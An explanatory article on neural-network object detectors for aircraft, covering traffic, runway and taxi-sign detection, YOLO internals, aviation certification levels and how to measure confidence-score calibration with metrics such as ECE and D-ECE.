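# Neural-network object detection in aircraft: confidence scores, verification and certification

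## What are object detectors used for in aircraft, and what must certified equipment show?

Object detection, a branch of computer vision, is finding and identifying things in an image. An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a category (aircraft, runway, sign) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most current detectors are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by fitting them to example images.

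Aircraft engineers want object detectors because one camera can do several jobs. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the company Xwing point out that the same cameras could be used to detect other aircraft in flight and to keep the aeroplane in its lane while it taxis, with less size, weight and power than some present sensors need. Like all avionics (an aircraft's electronic equipment), these systems must be certified, which means the manufacturer must show an aviation authority that they are safe enough for their purpose. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

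### Traffic, runways and signs

Controllers and collision-avoidance equipment find most aircraft through the transponder, a radio that answers interrogations with the aircraft's identity or altitude. Some gliders, balloons, light aeroplanes and drones have no transponder. Engineers call these aircraft non-cooperative traffic, and pilots usually avoid them by looking out of the window. A camera with a detector could help the pilot spot them, or watch for them on an aircraft with nobody aboard. *CoDANN II*, by EASA and the company Daedalean, examines this use and includes a hazard assessment.

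Some aircraft use radar for detection, and Gariel and colleagues compare it with cameras. A radar sends out its own energy and calculates range from the echo's travel time, and its maker can model every step from physics. A camera does not measure range, and a distant aeroplane's appearance changes with light, weather and background in more ways than anyone can practically model. Trained networks handle that variety much better than hand-written algorithms, but engineers cannot build the safety case from physical principles and have to judge the network by statistics on its results.

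Failing to detect another aircraft leaves less time to avoid it. *Safety-Aware Forward Detection in Networked ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV Flight* (2026), a study of radio sensing for drones, treats a miss inside the "safety reaction distance" as an approximate measure of collision risk, because the drone may have too little time left to turn away. The same reasoning applies to cameras, since the closing speed does not depend on the sensor. A false alarm makes the aircraft manoeuvre unnecessarily, possibly towards real traffic, and a pilot who has seen enough false alarms will start to ignore the alerts.

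On approach, the detector locates the runway in the image. Other software can then use the runway's position and outline to work out where the aircraft is relative to the landing point. This would help at airports without a radio landing aid, or serve as a check on satellite navigation. If the detector misses the runway, the crew loses this guidance but can continue with other instruments, or abandon the landing and climb. A false alarm, such as a taxiway or road labelled as a runway, is more dangerous because the guidance still looks normal while it leads to the wrong place. A badly placed box on the right runway has much the same effect.

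No entry in the FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes concerns cameras, but its ratings for existing equipment give an idea of the stakes. The document is *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), better known by its number, AC 23.1309-1E, and the FAA lists it as active. On a Category I approach, the least demanding kind of precision instrument approach, the FAA rates the loss of flight guidance commands as minor, since the pilot should notice and turn to other displays. It rates misleading commands as major, since the pilot may for a while follow them. An autopilot that malfunctions without warning ranges from major to catastrophic, depending on how much control it has over the aeroplane. For a traffic display the same list has minor for loss and minor to major for misleading information, on the ground that the pilot remains responsible for seeing and avoiding others.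 A detector that steers by itself could not lean on that argument. (The FAA offers the list as a partial guide for light aeroplanes on instrument flights and warns against applying it indiscriminately.)

The third job is on the ground. Taxiing at a busy airport means reading signs while watching for vehicles, other aircraft and debris. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, designed a hypothetical sign reader and gave the same network three different uses:

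- A voice reads each sign aloud to the pilot, who can still see it. A missed or spurious sign matters little.
- A safety monitor looks for signs such as "do not enter", warns the crew, and brakes the aircraft if they fail to react. A miss removes a safeguard. A false alarm can stop the aircraft for no reason, although the pilot can override the brake.
- A fully autonomous aircraft uses the signs to know where it is. Here a missed or invented sign could put it on a runway in front of landing traffic.

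The same pattern holds for debris and obstacles, where a miss risks a collision or damage and a false alarm risks a needless stop. The sign reader example shows that the danger of an error depends on how the output is used. The demands on the network differ greatly across the three designs, even if it is equally accurate in all of them.

### How engineers score a detector

Training a detector requires images for which someone has recorded the true category and position of each object. This record is called the ground truth. The rectangle that marks an object's position is called a bounding box.

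*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training routine. Developers split their labelled images into training, validation and test sets. They run the training images through the network in batches, measure how far the outputs are from the ground truth, and adjust every weight to reduce the error. After each full pass, they measure the error on the validation images to detect whether the network has begun to memorise its training examples and stopped improving on new ones. They set the test images aside until the end. After training, they freeze the weights, and the network only performs inference, which means computing outputs for new images. Some networks continue learning in service, but the aviation proposals discussed here exclude them because changes made in flight would not have been checked.

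For the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues used 500 flight-simulator images covering four airports and kept 30% of them for testing. They added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. That is enough for a demonstration, but for certification Gariel and colleagues want the final test images to come at least from different flights from the training images, and preferably from an independent party.

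To decide whether a box is right, engineers compare it with the ground truth by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = shared area / total area covered

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose a sign is 40 pixels wide and 15 high, a typical size in the sign reader's images, and the network returns a box of the right size but 4 pixels too far to the right. Each box covers 600 pixels. They share 36 × 15 = 540 pixels and together cover 600 + 600 − 540 = 660, so the IoU is 540/660, or about 0.82. For a distant aircraft that fills only 10 × 4 pixels, the same 4-pixel error gives an IoU of 24/56, or about 0.43.

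Developers set an overlap threshold, often 0.5, above which a box counts as a correct detection. The sign's box meets that threshold, but the aircraft's box does not. The aircraft therefore counts as a missed detection, and its misplaced box also counts as a false alarm, even though the network detected something in roughly the right spot. This rule affects small, distant objects most, and in the traffic task those are the ones a crew would like to know about early.

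Two ratios summarize the counts. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and it falls with every miss. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and it falls with every false alarm. If a set of images contains 100 signs and the detector returns 96 boxes, of which 90 are correct, recall is 90% and precision is about 94%. Reporting more boxes usually raises recall but lowers precision, so neither figure means much alone.

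Metric names in the aviation literature can be misleading. Dmitriev and colleagues require an "average sign detection precision" above 95%, but they define it as correct detections divided by the number of real signs, which is usually called recall. A network could meet that requirement and still return many false alarms. Gariel and colleagues propose separate limits on misses and false alarms, both overall and in particular situations, so that a good average cannot hide poor performance when, say, the other aircraft is very close.

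### From a failure to a permitted rate

None of these ratios is yet a safety requirement. In aviation, safety requirements start from the functions of the aircraft. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list these functions, consider how each could fail, and rank the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. This produces a set of failure conditions. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the analysis must cover malfunction and unintended function as well as equipment that stops working.

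That matters a lot for detectors because their typical error is silent. An empty traffic display looks the same whether the sky is clear of traffic or the network has missed an aircraft. Under the FAA's small-aeroplane guidance, designers should avoid probable failures that give a "safe" indication of an unsafe condition. Misleading information also tends to have at least as severe a rating in the guidance's list as missing information. For instance, the list classifies total loss of the altitude display as hazardous and a wrong altitude shown without warning as catastrophic.

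For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the ranks and limits the average probability per flight hour for each. This probability is the number of occurrences that engineers predict over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the hours that those aeroplanes will fly. Each rank also has a design assurance level (DAL), a letter indicating how rigorous the development is. The table compares the limits for large aeroplanes with those for the lightest class in the small-aeroplane guidance, typically aeroplanes with a single piston engine that weigh up to 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg).

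| Failure condition | Typical effect | Large aeroplanes: limit per flight hour, DAL | Lightest class: limit per flight hour, DAL of primary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, D | 1 in 1,000, D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000, C | 1 in 10,000, C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million, B | 1 in 100,000, C |
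| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion, A | 1 in a million, C |

Level E is for functions with no effect on safety. The limits are order-of-magnitude values, and the FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. At the limits in the table, a given major failure condition would occur about 900 times in the life of that fleet, a hazardous one would occur about 9 times, and a catastrophic one would most likely not occur at all.

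The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a target for the whole aeroplane. According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European guidance text, the aim for new designs was no more than one serious accident per ten million flight hours from all such failure conditions together. Nobody can check this total before analysing every system on the aeroplane. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

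With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also treats the probability calculation as a supplement to engineering judgment, and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

A pump wears out, and its maker can count how often pumps of that type fail. A programming mistake, by contrast, is present from the first flight and affects the software's behavior whenever the inputs trigger it. The FAA distinguishes the two by defining a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

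Engineers can find development errors in simple equipment by testing everything. For complex functions, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical, and allows development assurance instead. This is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors. The work must be more rigorous when the possible effect is worse. In its response to Airbus's comments on a proposed rule change, EASA likewise said that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, such as DAL A.

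Two industry standards set out most of these requirements. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including the assignment of assurance levels. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, lists the objectives that software developers must meet at each level.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) go through those objectives in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. For example, levels A to C require developers to write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from directly, but level D does not. Machine learning conflicts with DO-178C over tracing such requirements to a network's weights. In the sign reader example, the voice is level D, the monitor with the brake is level C, and the autonomous aircraft is level B or A.

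Level A does not mean a software failure rate of one in a billion hours. A mailing-list post, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, quotes what appears to be an earlier edition of DO-178 on this question. The standard's drafters had hoped to set numerical requirements for the errors that remain after verification. They concluded that no available method of estimating those errors gave results trustworthy enough for the purpose, so they offered no guidance on software error rates.

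The less strict requirements for light aeroplanes, in the last column of the table, are based on accident history. The FAA started from roughly one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility for light single-engine aeroplanes and attributed about a tenth of those to the aeroplane's systems. It then divided that rate among some ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which gives a limit of one in a million per flight hour for each. The limits are stricter for bigger aeroplanes, and for commuter aeroplanes the catastrophic limit is again one in a billion, with level A for the primary system. A runway detector that served as the primary system for a function with a catastrophic failure condition would therefore need level A on an airliner and, as a rule, level C on a light single.

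## How does a detector produce a category, a position and a confidence score?

Several aviation studies use single-stage detectors, which compute all their boxes in one pass through the network. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues introduced the best-known family, YOLO, in *You Only Look Once* (2015), and the company Ultralytics now develops one of its main lines. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) trained a small YOLOv5 network to find runways, and Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (*LARD 2.0*, 2026) did the same with YOLOv8 and YOLO11. The versions differ in detail but process an image in much the same steps.

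### From pixels to candidate boxes

A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels, a common input size, enters the network as about 1.2 million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Most of the network's layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, typically 3 × 3, across the image. At each place, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light. Later layers apply the same operation to earlier feature maps, so their patterns cover more of the image and can be as complex as a wing or a set of runway stripes.

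The maps also shrink as the image passes through the network. A typical YOLO network ends with three maps, whose cells are spaced 8, 16 and 32 image pixels apart in each direction. This spacing is called the stride. The finest map is used for small objects and the coarsest for large ones. *YOLOv3*, from 2018, also enlarges the coarse maps and combines them with finer ones, so that each small cell has some information about its surroundings.

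On a 640-pixel image, the three maps have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in total. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports one candidate box per cell, also 8,400 in total, for the one of its network's two outputs that still contains duplicates. The network computes all 8,400 boxes for every image, even one of empty sky, and only their scores indicate which, if any, contain an aircraft. The 2015 version of YOLO had a 7 × 7 grid with two boxes per cell, so it produced 98 candidates.

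### The box

The network finds each box by regression, outputting quantities rather than choosing among options. The 2015 version of YOLO output each box's centre, width and height directly. YOLOv2 to YOLOv5 start from anchors, which are preset rectangles of various shapes, and output corrections to them. According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), YOLOv8 removed anchors. It outputs the distances from the centre of the cell to the box's left, top, right and bottom edges.

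Suppose a cell of the fine map has its centre at pixel (324, 180), and the four distances are 1.2 cells to the left, 0.5 up, 1.3 to the right and 0.5 down. A cell is 8 pixels wide, so the box reaches from 314.4 to 334.4 horizontally and from 176 to 184 vertically. It is 20 pixels wide and 8 high.

YOLOv8 and YOLO11 calculate each distance as a weighted average of 16 possible values, from 0 to 15 cells. The network predicts the weights, which sum to 1. YOLO26 outputs the distance directly, which makes the network smaller and removes the 15-cell limit. All three models give the final box as four numbers with no margin of error, whereas some networks that locate runway corners also output a variance.

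### The score

For each category the last layer produces a raw number called a logit, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. Two functions can turn logits into values between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

softmax(zᵢ) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₘ))

Here z is a logit, m is the number of categories and e is about 2.718. The sigmoid computes each category's score separately, while the softmax makes the scores sum to 1, so one score can rise only if others fall.

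If a network with two categories, aircraft and bird, produces logits of 2 and 1 (invented for this example), the softmax gives 0.73 for aircraft and 0.27 for bird. Logits of −4 and −5 would suggest that neither is present, but the softmax gives the same scores because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.73 for the first pair and 0.02 and 0.01 for the second. A softmax detector therefore needs another way to report that no object is present, such as a background category or a separate object score.

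*YOLOv3* (2018) replaced the softmax with independent sigmoids because a softmax assumes that each box has exactly one label. Some image collections have overlapping labels, such as "woman" and "person".

The object score is an additional output for whether the box contains any object at all. Redmon and colleagues defined it as the probability of an object multiplied by the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, and then multiplied it by the category output:

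Pr(category | object) × Pr(object) × IoU = Pr(category) × IoU

In flight there is no true box, so the network cannot compute the IoU. It outputs a number that training has pushed towards this product. Later versions with an object score also multiply two outputs:

confidence score = object score × category score

A confidence score of 0.64 could come from multiplying an object score of 0.8 by a category score of 0.8, or an object score of 0.99 by a category score of 0.65. A user who sees only the final list cannot tell which. The name "confidence" also suggests a probability of being right, but that needs checking against how often detections with a given score are correct.

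YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 have a separate object score. Ultralytics dropped it in YOLOv8, and YOLO11 and YOLO26 also lack it. In YOLO26, each candidate consists of four box values and one value per category, so a network trained only on runways outputs five numbers per candidate, where YOLOv5 would output six. The category score alone must therefore be low for empty background.

### What training rewards

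Training lowers a total error called the loss, so the definition of the loss determines what the outputs mean. In the 2015 version, the loss adds up squared differences between the outputs and their targets. When an object's centre falls in a cell, the better-fitting of the cell's two boxes is assigned to that object, and the target for that box's confidence is its IoU with the ground truth. For all other boxes the target is zero. Most cells in most images are empty, and Redmon and colleagues found that the number of empty cells could push every score towards zero. They therefore halved the weight of the empty boxes' confidence errors and multiplied the weight of position errors by five. Category errors count only in cells that contain an object.

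YOLOv5 has three separate parts in its loss, which Ultralytics lists in its documentation. The category and object scores use binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the score and y is the target. If there is an aircraft (y = 1), a score of 0.9 costs 0.11. If there is none (y = 0), the same score costs 2.3 and a score of 0.999 costs 6.9. Confident mistakes are expensive, which is a reason to hope that the scores mean something. The third part concerns the box, and falls as the overlap improves and as the centres and proportions of the two boxes come closer together.

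Ultralytics also weights the object errors by map, at 4.0 for the finest, 1.0 for the middle and 0.4 for the coarsest, so that the many small cells contribute properly. These formulas don't account for danger, so unless the developers add a weight for it, an aircraft on a collision course counts the same as one of equal size flying away.

### Removing duplicates: an example

Neighbouring cells often produce a box for the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates in four steps:

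1. Discard every candidate with a score below the confidence threshold.
2. Keep the remaining candidate with the highest score.
3. Delete all others of the same category whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with whatever is left.

In this example with invented numbers, a distant aircraft fills 20 × 8 pixels. A network with an object score produces three candidates of the same size, each shifted sideways. The overlap limit is 0.5.

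| Candidate | Shift from true position | Object × category | Score | IoU with true box | IoU with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 pixel right | 0.80 × 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.90 | – |
| B | 3 pixels left | 0.75 × 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| C | 9 pixels right | 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

With a score threshold of 0.3, all three boxes pass step 1. The detector keeps A, which has the highest score, and removes B, which overlaps A by 0.67. It also keeps C, which overlaps A by only 0.43, and so reports two aircraft where there is one. A counts as correct and C as a false alarm.

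With a threshold of 0.7, no candidate passes, so the detector misses the aircraft, even though candidate A was only one pixel off. Any threshold between 0.36 and 0.64 would have given the right answer for this image, but the developers have to pick one value for all images before the flight.

Lowering the overlap limit to 0.4 would also have removed C. But it would delete a real second aircraft's box whenever that box overlapped the first aircraft's by more than 0.4, which could happen when two aircraft fly close together or one passes behind the other.

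Some newer networks avoid suppression. YOLO26 has two sets of final layers, or heads. In training, one head learns from up to ten candidates per object, and its output needs suppression. The other learns from a single candidate per object, so it should produce few duplicates, and it returns at most 300 detections per image. Jocher and colleagues made the suppression-free head the default in June 2026. Ultralytics has since made suppression the default again, and its *New Release* gives better accuracy as the reason. The difference is small. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Ultralytics reports accuracy scores for the largest model of 57.5 out of 100 with suppression and 56.9 without.

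### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false alarms and adds missed detections. Lowering it does the opposite, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. As Dario and colleagues note, developers commonly choose the value that maximises some measure such as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Written in counts, this is 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses). A miss and a false alarm therefore have exactly the same weight. Another invented example, with 100 real aircraft in the test images, shows the consequence:

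| Threshold | Correct detections | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94 | 6 | 30 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 8 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 74 | 26 | 2 | 0.84 |

F1 is highest at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and is the same at 0.3 and 0.7, although the detector misses 6 aircraft at 0.3 and 26 at 0.7. For a drone with no pilot, 0.3 may well be the better choice if the flight software can cope with the extra false alarms. It may not be for a sign reader that can brake the aircraft. F1 is a reasonable default for comparing networks, but the separate limits on misses and false alarms that Gariel and colleagues propose are better suited to setting a safety-related parameter.

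F1 also depends on the test images. For most of a real flight, no other aircraft is in view, but a test set with an aircraft in nearly every frame reveals little about false alarms in empty sky.

Dario and colleagues calculated a confidence threshold of 0.695 for their runway detector. They had required an IoU of 0.7 for a correct detection, rather than the usual 0.5, because landing needs an accurate position. Bougacha and colleagues use a confidence threshold of 0.5 to define a predicted runway, and the online demonstration of YOLO26 starts at 0.25. These confidence thresholds are not comparable because each trained network produces its own range of scores, so developers have to choose the threshold again after retraining.

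Published accuracy is often given as average precision, which summarises precision over the whole range of recall as the confidence threshold is lowered, so it doesn't describe performance at any one threshold. Gariel and colleagues trained their aircraft detector on 724 images and measured an average precision of 79% on 379 others. That figure alone isn't enough to work out how many aircraft the detector would miss in use. Average precision also depends on the IoU required for a detection to count as correct. The YOLOv8 network that Bougacha and colleagues trained on runways within their intended approach conditions reached 97% when an IoU of 0.5 was enough, and 81% when they required 0.75. The network nearly always found the runway, but its boxes were often somewhat inaccurate.

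### Two-stage and transformer detectors

A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. Redmon and colleagues report that the early R-CNN used about 2,000 proposals and took more than 40 seconds per image. Faster R-CNN generated the proposals within the network, which made it considerably faster, though still too slow for live video at the time. These networks usually score each region with a softmax over the object categories and an extra background category. In the 2015 comparison, YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, but placed its boxes less accurately. Both designs have changed a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

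Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, use a fixed number of queries, which are learned sets of numbers, instead of a grid of candidates. For each query, the detector uses a mechanism called attention to collect information from the whole image, then produces one box with its category scores. Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so duplicates are rare and suppression is unnecessary. Jocher and colleagues object that many of these networks need special operations or fixed image sizes that complicate their use on small computers, which would matter on an aircraft too. The two families are converging, however. In a September 2026 revision of their overview, Sapkota and Karkee describe a preview of YOLO27 in which the two larger models use queries and the two smaller ones keep the older design.

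All of these detectors return scored boxes, and the developer still has to choose a threshold.

### Why distant aircraft are hard

A simple camera model shows how few pixels there are to work with. The width of an object in the image is

width in pixels = f × real width / distance

where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Bougacha and colleagues use images 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, which gives f = 512 / tan 30°, or about 887. The table applies this to a light aeroplane with a wingspan of 11 metres, seen head-on. The last column assumes that both aircraft fly at 100 knots, straight at each other.

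| Distance | Width in 1,024-pixel image | Width after shrinking to 640 pixels | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 m | 26 pixels | 16 pixels | 4 s |
| 750 m | 13 pixels | 8 pixels | 7 s |
| 1,500 m | 6.5 pixels | 4 pixels | 15 s |
| 3,000 m | 3 pixels | 2 pixels | 29 s |

Wingspan overstates how visible an aircraft is, because the wings are thin. At 1,500 metres, an aeroplane 2.7 metres high is less than 2 pixels high in the full image and about 1 pixel high in the smaller one. Gariel and colleagues tested their detector in four distance bands up to 1,500 metres and, as they expected, it did better at close range, but collision avoidance most needs good detection at long range. Runways are easier to detect, since they are large and the aircraft approaches along a known path, but even a runway 45 metres wide spans less than 7 pixels at 6,000 metres.

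The grid makes a distant aircraft even harder to detect. At 1,500 metres the aeroplane in the 640-pixel image is smaller than a single cell of the finest map, so the details that distinguish it from a bird or a speck of dirt are merged with its surroundings and can be lost. A small object can also be left out of training, because recent YOLO versions assign an object only to cells whose centres lie inside its true box, as Jocher and colleagues explain. Cell centres are 8 pixels apart, so a box of 4 × 1 pixels contains one in only about 1 of 16 positions. In the other 15, the network learns nothing from that aircraft about how to find or place it. YOLO26 corrects this by treating such a box as larger when it selects the cells, but it still uses the true size as the target for the position.

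Another remedy is a 15° lens, which would make the aeroplane at 1,500 metres 28 pixels wide, but covering the original square field of view would then take about sixteen cameras. Doubling the input from 640 to 1,280 pixels on each side quadruples the number of pixels to process. Ultralytics also offers a YOLO26 layout with an additional map for small objects, but users must train it themselves. With a 4-pixel stride, the map would add 25,600 candidates to the original 8,400 in a 640-pixel image, and each added candidate could produce a false alarm.

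## Is the confidence score the probability that a detection is correct?

Usually not. Boxes with higher scores tend to be right more often, but nobody can assume that 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct without checking. Engineers call a network calibrated when its scores match the observed frequencies. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the EASA and Daedalean study of traffic detection, write the condition as

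P(correct | score = p) = p

for every value of p, so about 30% of the detections scored 0.7 should be wrong. One of their examples is a network that outputs 0.4 for a fixed-wing aircraft, 0.3 for a rotorcraft and 0.3 for background. These look like probabilities, but the softmax makes any three logits add up to 1.

A threshold can work without calibration, because developers choose it by counting errors on labelled images. Calibration matters once other software uses the score itself. For example, a tracker that combines detections from successive frames may give a box scored 0.9 more weight than one scored 0.6. Cima and colleagues want developers to examine calibration especially carefully in that case.

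### Measuring the gap

Developers measure calibration on labelled images that were not used in training. They sort the detections into bins by score, then compare the mean score in each bin with the share of its detections that are correct.

Suppose 1,000 detections have scores near 0.9 and 820 of them are correct. The scores are then about 0.08 too high, and anyone who trusted them would expect about 100 wrong boxes but get 180. If the detections are independent, chance accounts for only about 2.4 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence). With 50 detections it would account for about 11 points, so chance alone could explain the same gap. Successive frames showing the same aircraft are far from independent, so a long video provides less evidence than the same number of independent detections would.

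The usual summary over all bins is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines as

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |Aⱼ − Cⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of detections in bin j, n is the total number of detections, Aⱼ is the share of bin j's detections that are correct, and Cⱼ is the bin's mean score. The table shows the example bin as part of an invented set of 2,000 detections.

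| Scores | Detections | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 600 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.021 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.069, or about 7 percentage points.

Boxes with scores near zero can make this average misleadingly low. Detectors produce many of them, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists them as a drawback of using ECE for detection. If the developers also counted 98,000 background candidates scored around 0.001, nearly all of them rightly low, the ECE would fall from 0.069 to about 0.002, with no improvement in the 2,000 detections that matter. Developers can avoid this by discarding everything below the operating threshold before measuring ECE. The ECE would still leave out missed aircraft, because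 they have no score.

### Why training produces overconfidence

A network is overconfident if its scores are higher than its share of correct answers. The cross-entropy loss encourages this. If a network classifies a training example correctly with a score of 0.9, doubling the logit raises the score to 0.988 and cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.012, even though the classification is no better. A large network can get nearly all its training examples right, so training can continue to lower the loss by inflating the logits. The network still makes mistakes on new images, and those mistakes get inflated scores too.

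According to Cima and colleagues, a 2005 study found that neural networks tended to be well calibrated, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held and linked the change to larger networks and newer training techniques. Guo's team studied classifiers, which assign one category to a whole image.

The pattern is less uniform for detectors. *Beyond Classification* (2023) describes modern detectors as "intrinsically miscalibrated" and says their errors vary with object size and the required IoU. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of driving scenes, YOLO networks had a consistently low ECE even in bad weather. The two-stage Faster R-CNN had an ECE of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain, and also did worse than the YOLO networks in fog, snow and darkness.

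Post-processing can also change how well the scores match the probability that a detection is correct. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's object scores were too low before post-processing and too high after it. A plausible reason is that the network produces many overlapping boxes for a real object, so removing duplicates deletes mostly correct boxes and keeps isolated false alarms. Developers therefore need to measure calibration on the final list of detections.

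### What counts as correct

Unlike a classifier's answer, a detection counts as correct or incorrect depending on the IoU that the developers require. If 820 of the 1,000 detections in the example reach an IoU of 0.5, perhaps only 640 reach 0.7, the minimum that Dario and colleagues set for runways. The gap then grows from 0.08 to 0.26 without any change in the network or its scores. A claim that a detector is calibrated therefore means little unless it includes the required IoU.

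Small objects make this worse, because an error of a few pixels can make a distant aircraft's box count as incorrect. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies the detection of people in infrared drone images, argues that IoU is an unreliable test of correctness for such tiny targets and replaces it with a measure of fit that does not depend on scale. Recalibrating the confidence scores cannot help if the labels "correct" and "incorrect" are nearly arbitrary.

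The score also combines how likely a box is to contain an object with how closely the box fits it. Redmon and colleagues trained YOLO's object score towards the IoU of the box, so a network that had learned this perfectly would give 0.8 to a box that certainly contains an aircraft and has an IoU of 0.8. If a detection counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more, all such boxes would be correct, and the network would appear underconfident even though its scores matched their training target.

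### Measures for detectors

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers et al., 2020) adapts ECE to detectors. Its detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) compares the score with precision, and can group detections by the position, width and height of the box as well as by score.

The extra sorting is needed because opposite errors cancel. Suppose 820 of the 1,000 detections near 0.9 are correct: 576 of the 600 close aircraft (96%) and 244 of the 400 distant ones (61%). The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.06 and 0.29, which average 0.15 when weighted by number, compared with 0.08 for the bin as a whole. If the developers lower every score in the bin to 0.82, the overall gap disappears, but the average over the two groups rises to 0.17 because the scores are now 0.14 too low for close aircraft and still 0.21 too high for distant ones. *The Box Size Confidence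 Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes a bias of this kind in real detectors.

Sorting detections into many groups requires a lot of data. Küppers and colleagues divided each of five quantities into five bins, which makes 3,125 combinations, so 10,000 detections would average about three per combination.

Oksuz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed a measure that includes the quality of the box. Their localisation-aware error (LaECE) compares the score in each bin with

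precision × average IoU of the correct detections

and averages the result over the categories, so that a common category cannot hide a rare one. If the 820 correct boxes in the example have an average IoU of 0.85, the score should be 0.82 × 0.85, or about 0.70.

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) drops the required IoU. Under its measure, LaECE₀, a detection's score should equal its IoU, or zero if the box matches nothing. In the paper's example, two detected cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48, so those are also their ideal scores under LaECE₀. Under D-ECE with a required IoU of 0.5, the ideal scores are 1 and 0, which would hide the second car.

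That is more informative, but the score is then no longer the probability that the detection is correct. This score may well be better for a landing aid, where a badly placed box misleads the guidance. A traffic alert depends more on whether an aircraft is present, which is closer to what D-ECE measures.

### How evaluations go wrong

Kuzucu and colleagues found that the usual way of testing calibration had produced misleading rankings. Most studies calculated D-ECE on detections scored above 0.30 but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, so the two measures covered different sets of detections. The fixed threshold also favoured some networks. Cal-DETR, a transformer detector with an extra training term for calibration, beat its competitors at 0.30, but temperature scaling did better at every other threshold they plotted.

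Another problem was that earlier studies had fitted their corrections on images from a collection other than COCO. On COCO, the baseline detector, D-DETR, had a D-ECE of 12.8 percentage points, and Cal-DETR had 8.7. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on images from the other collection, the error rose to 14.2. Fitting it on held-out COCO images reduced the error to 1.3.

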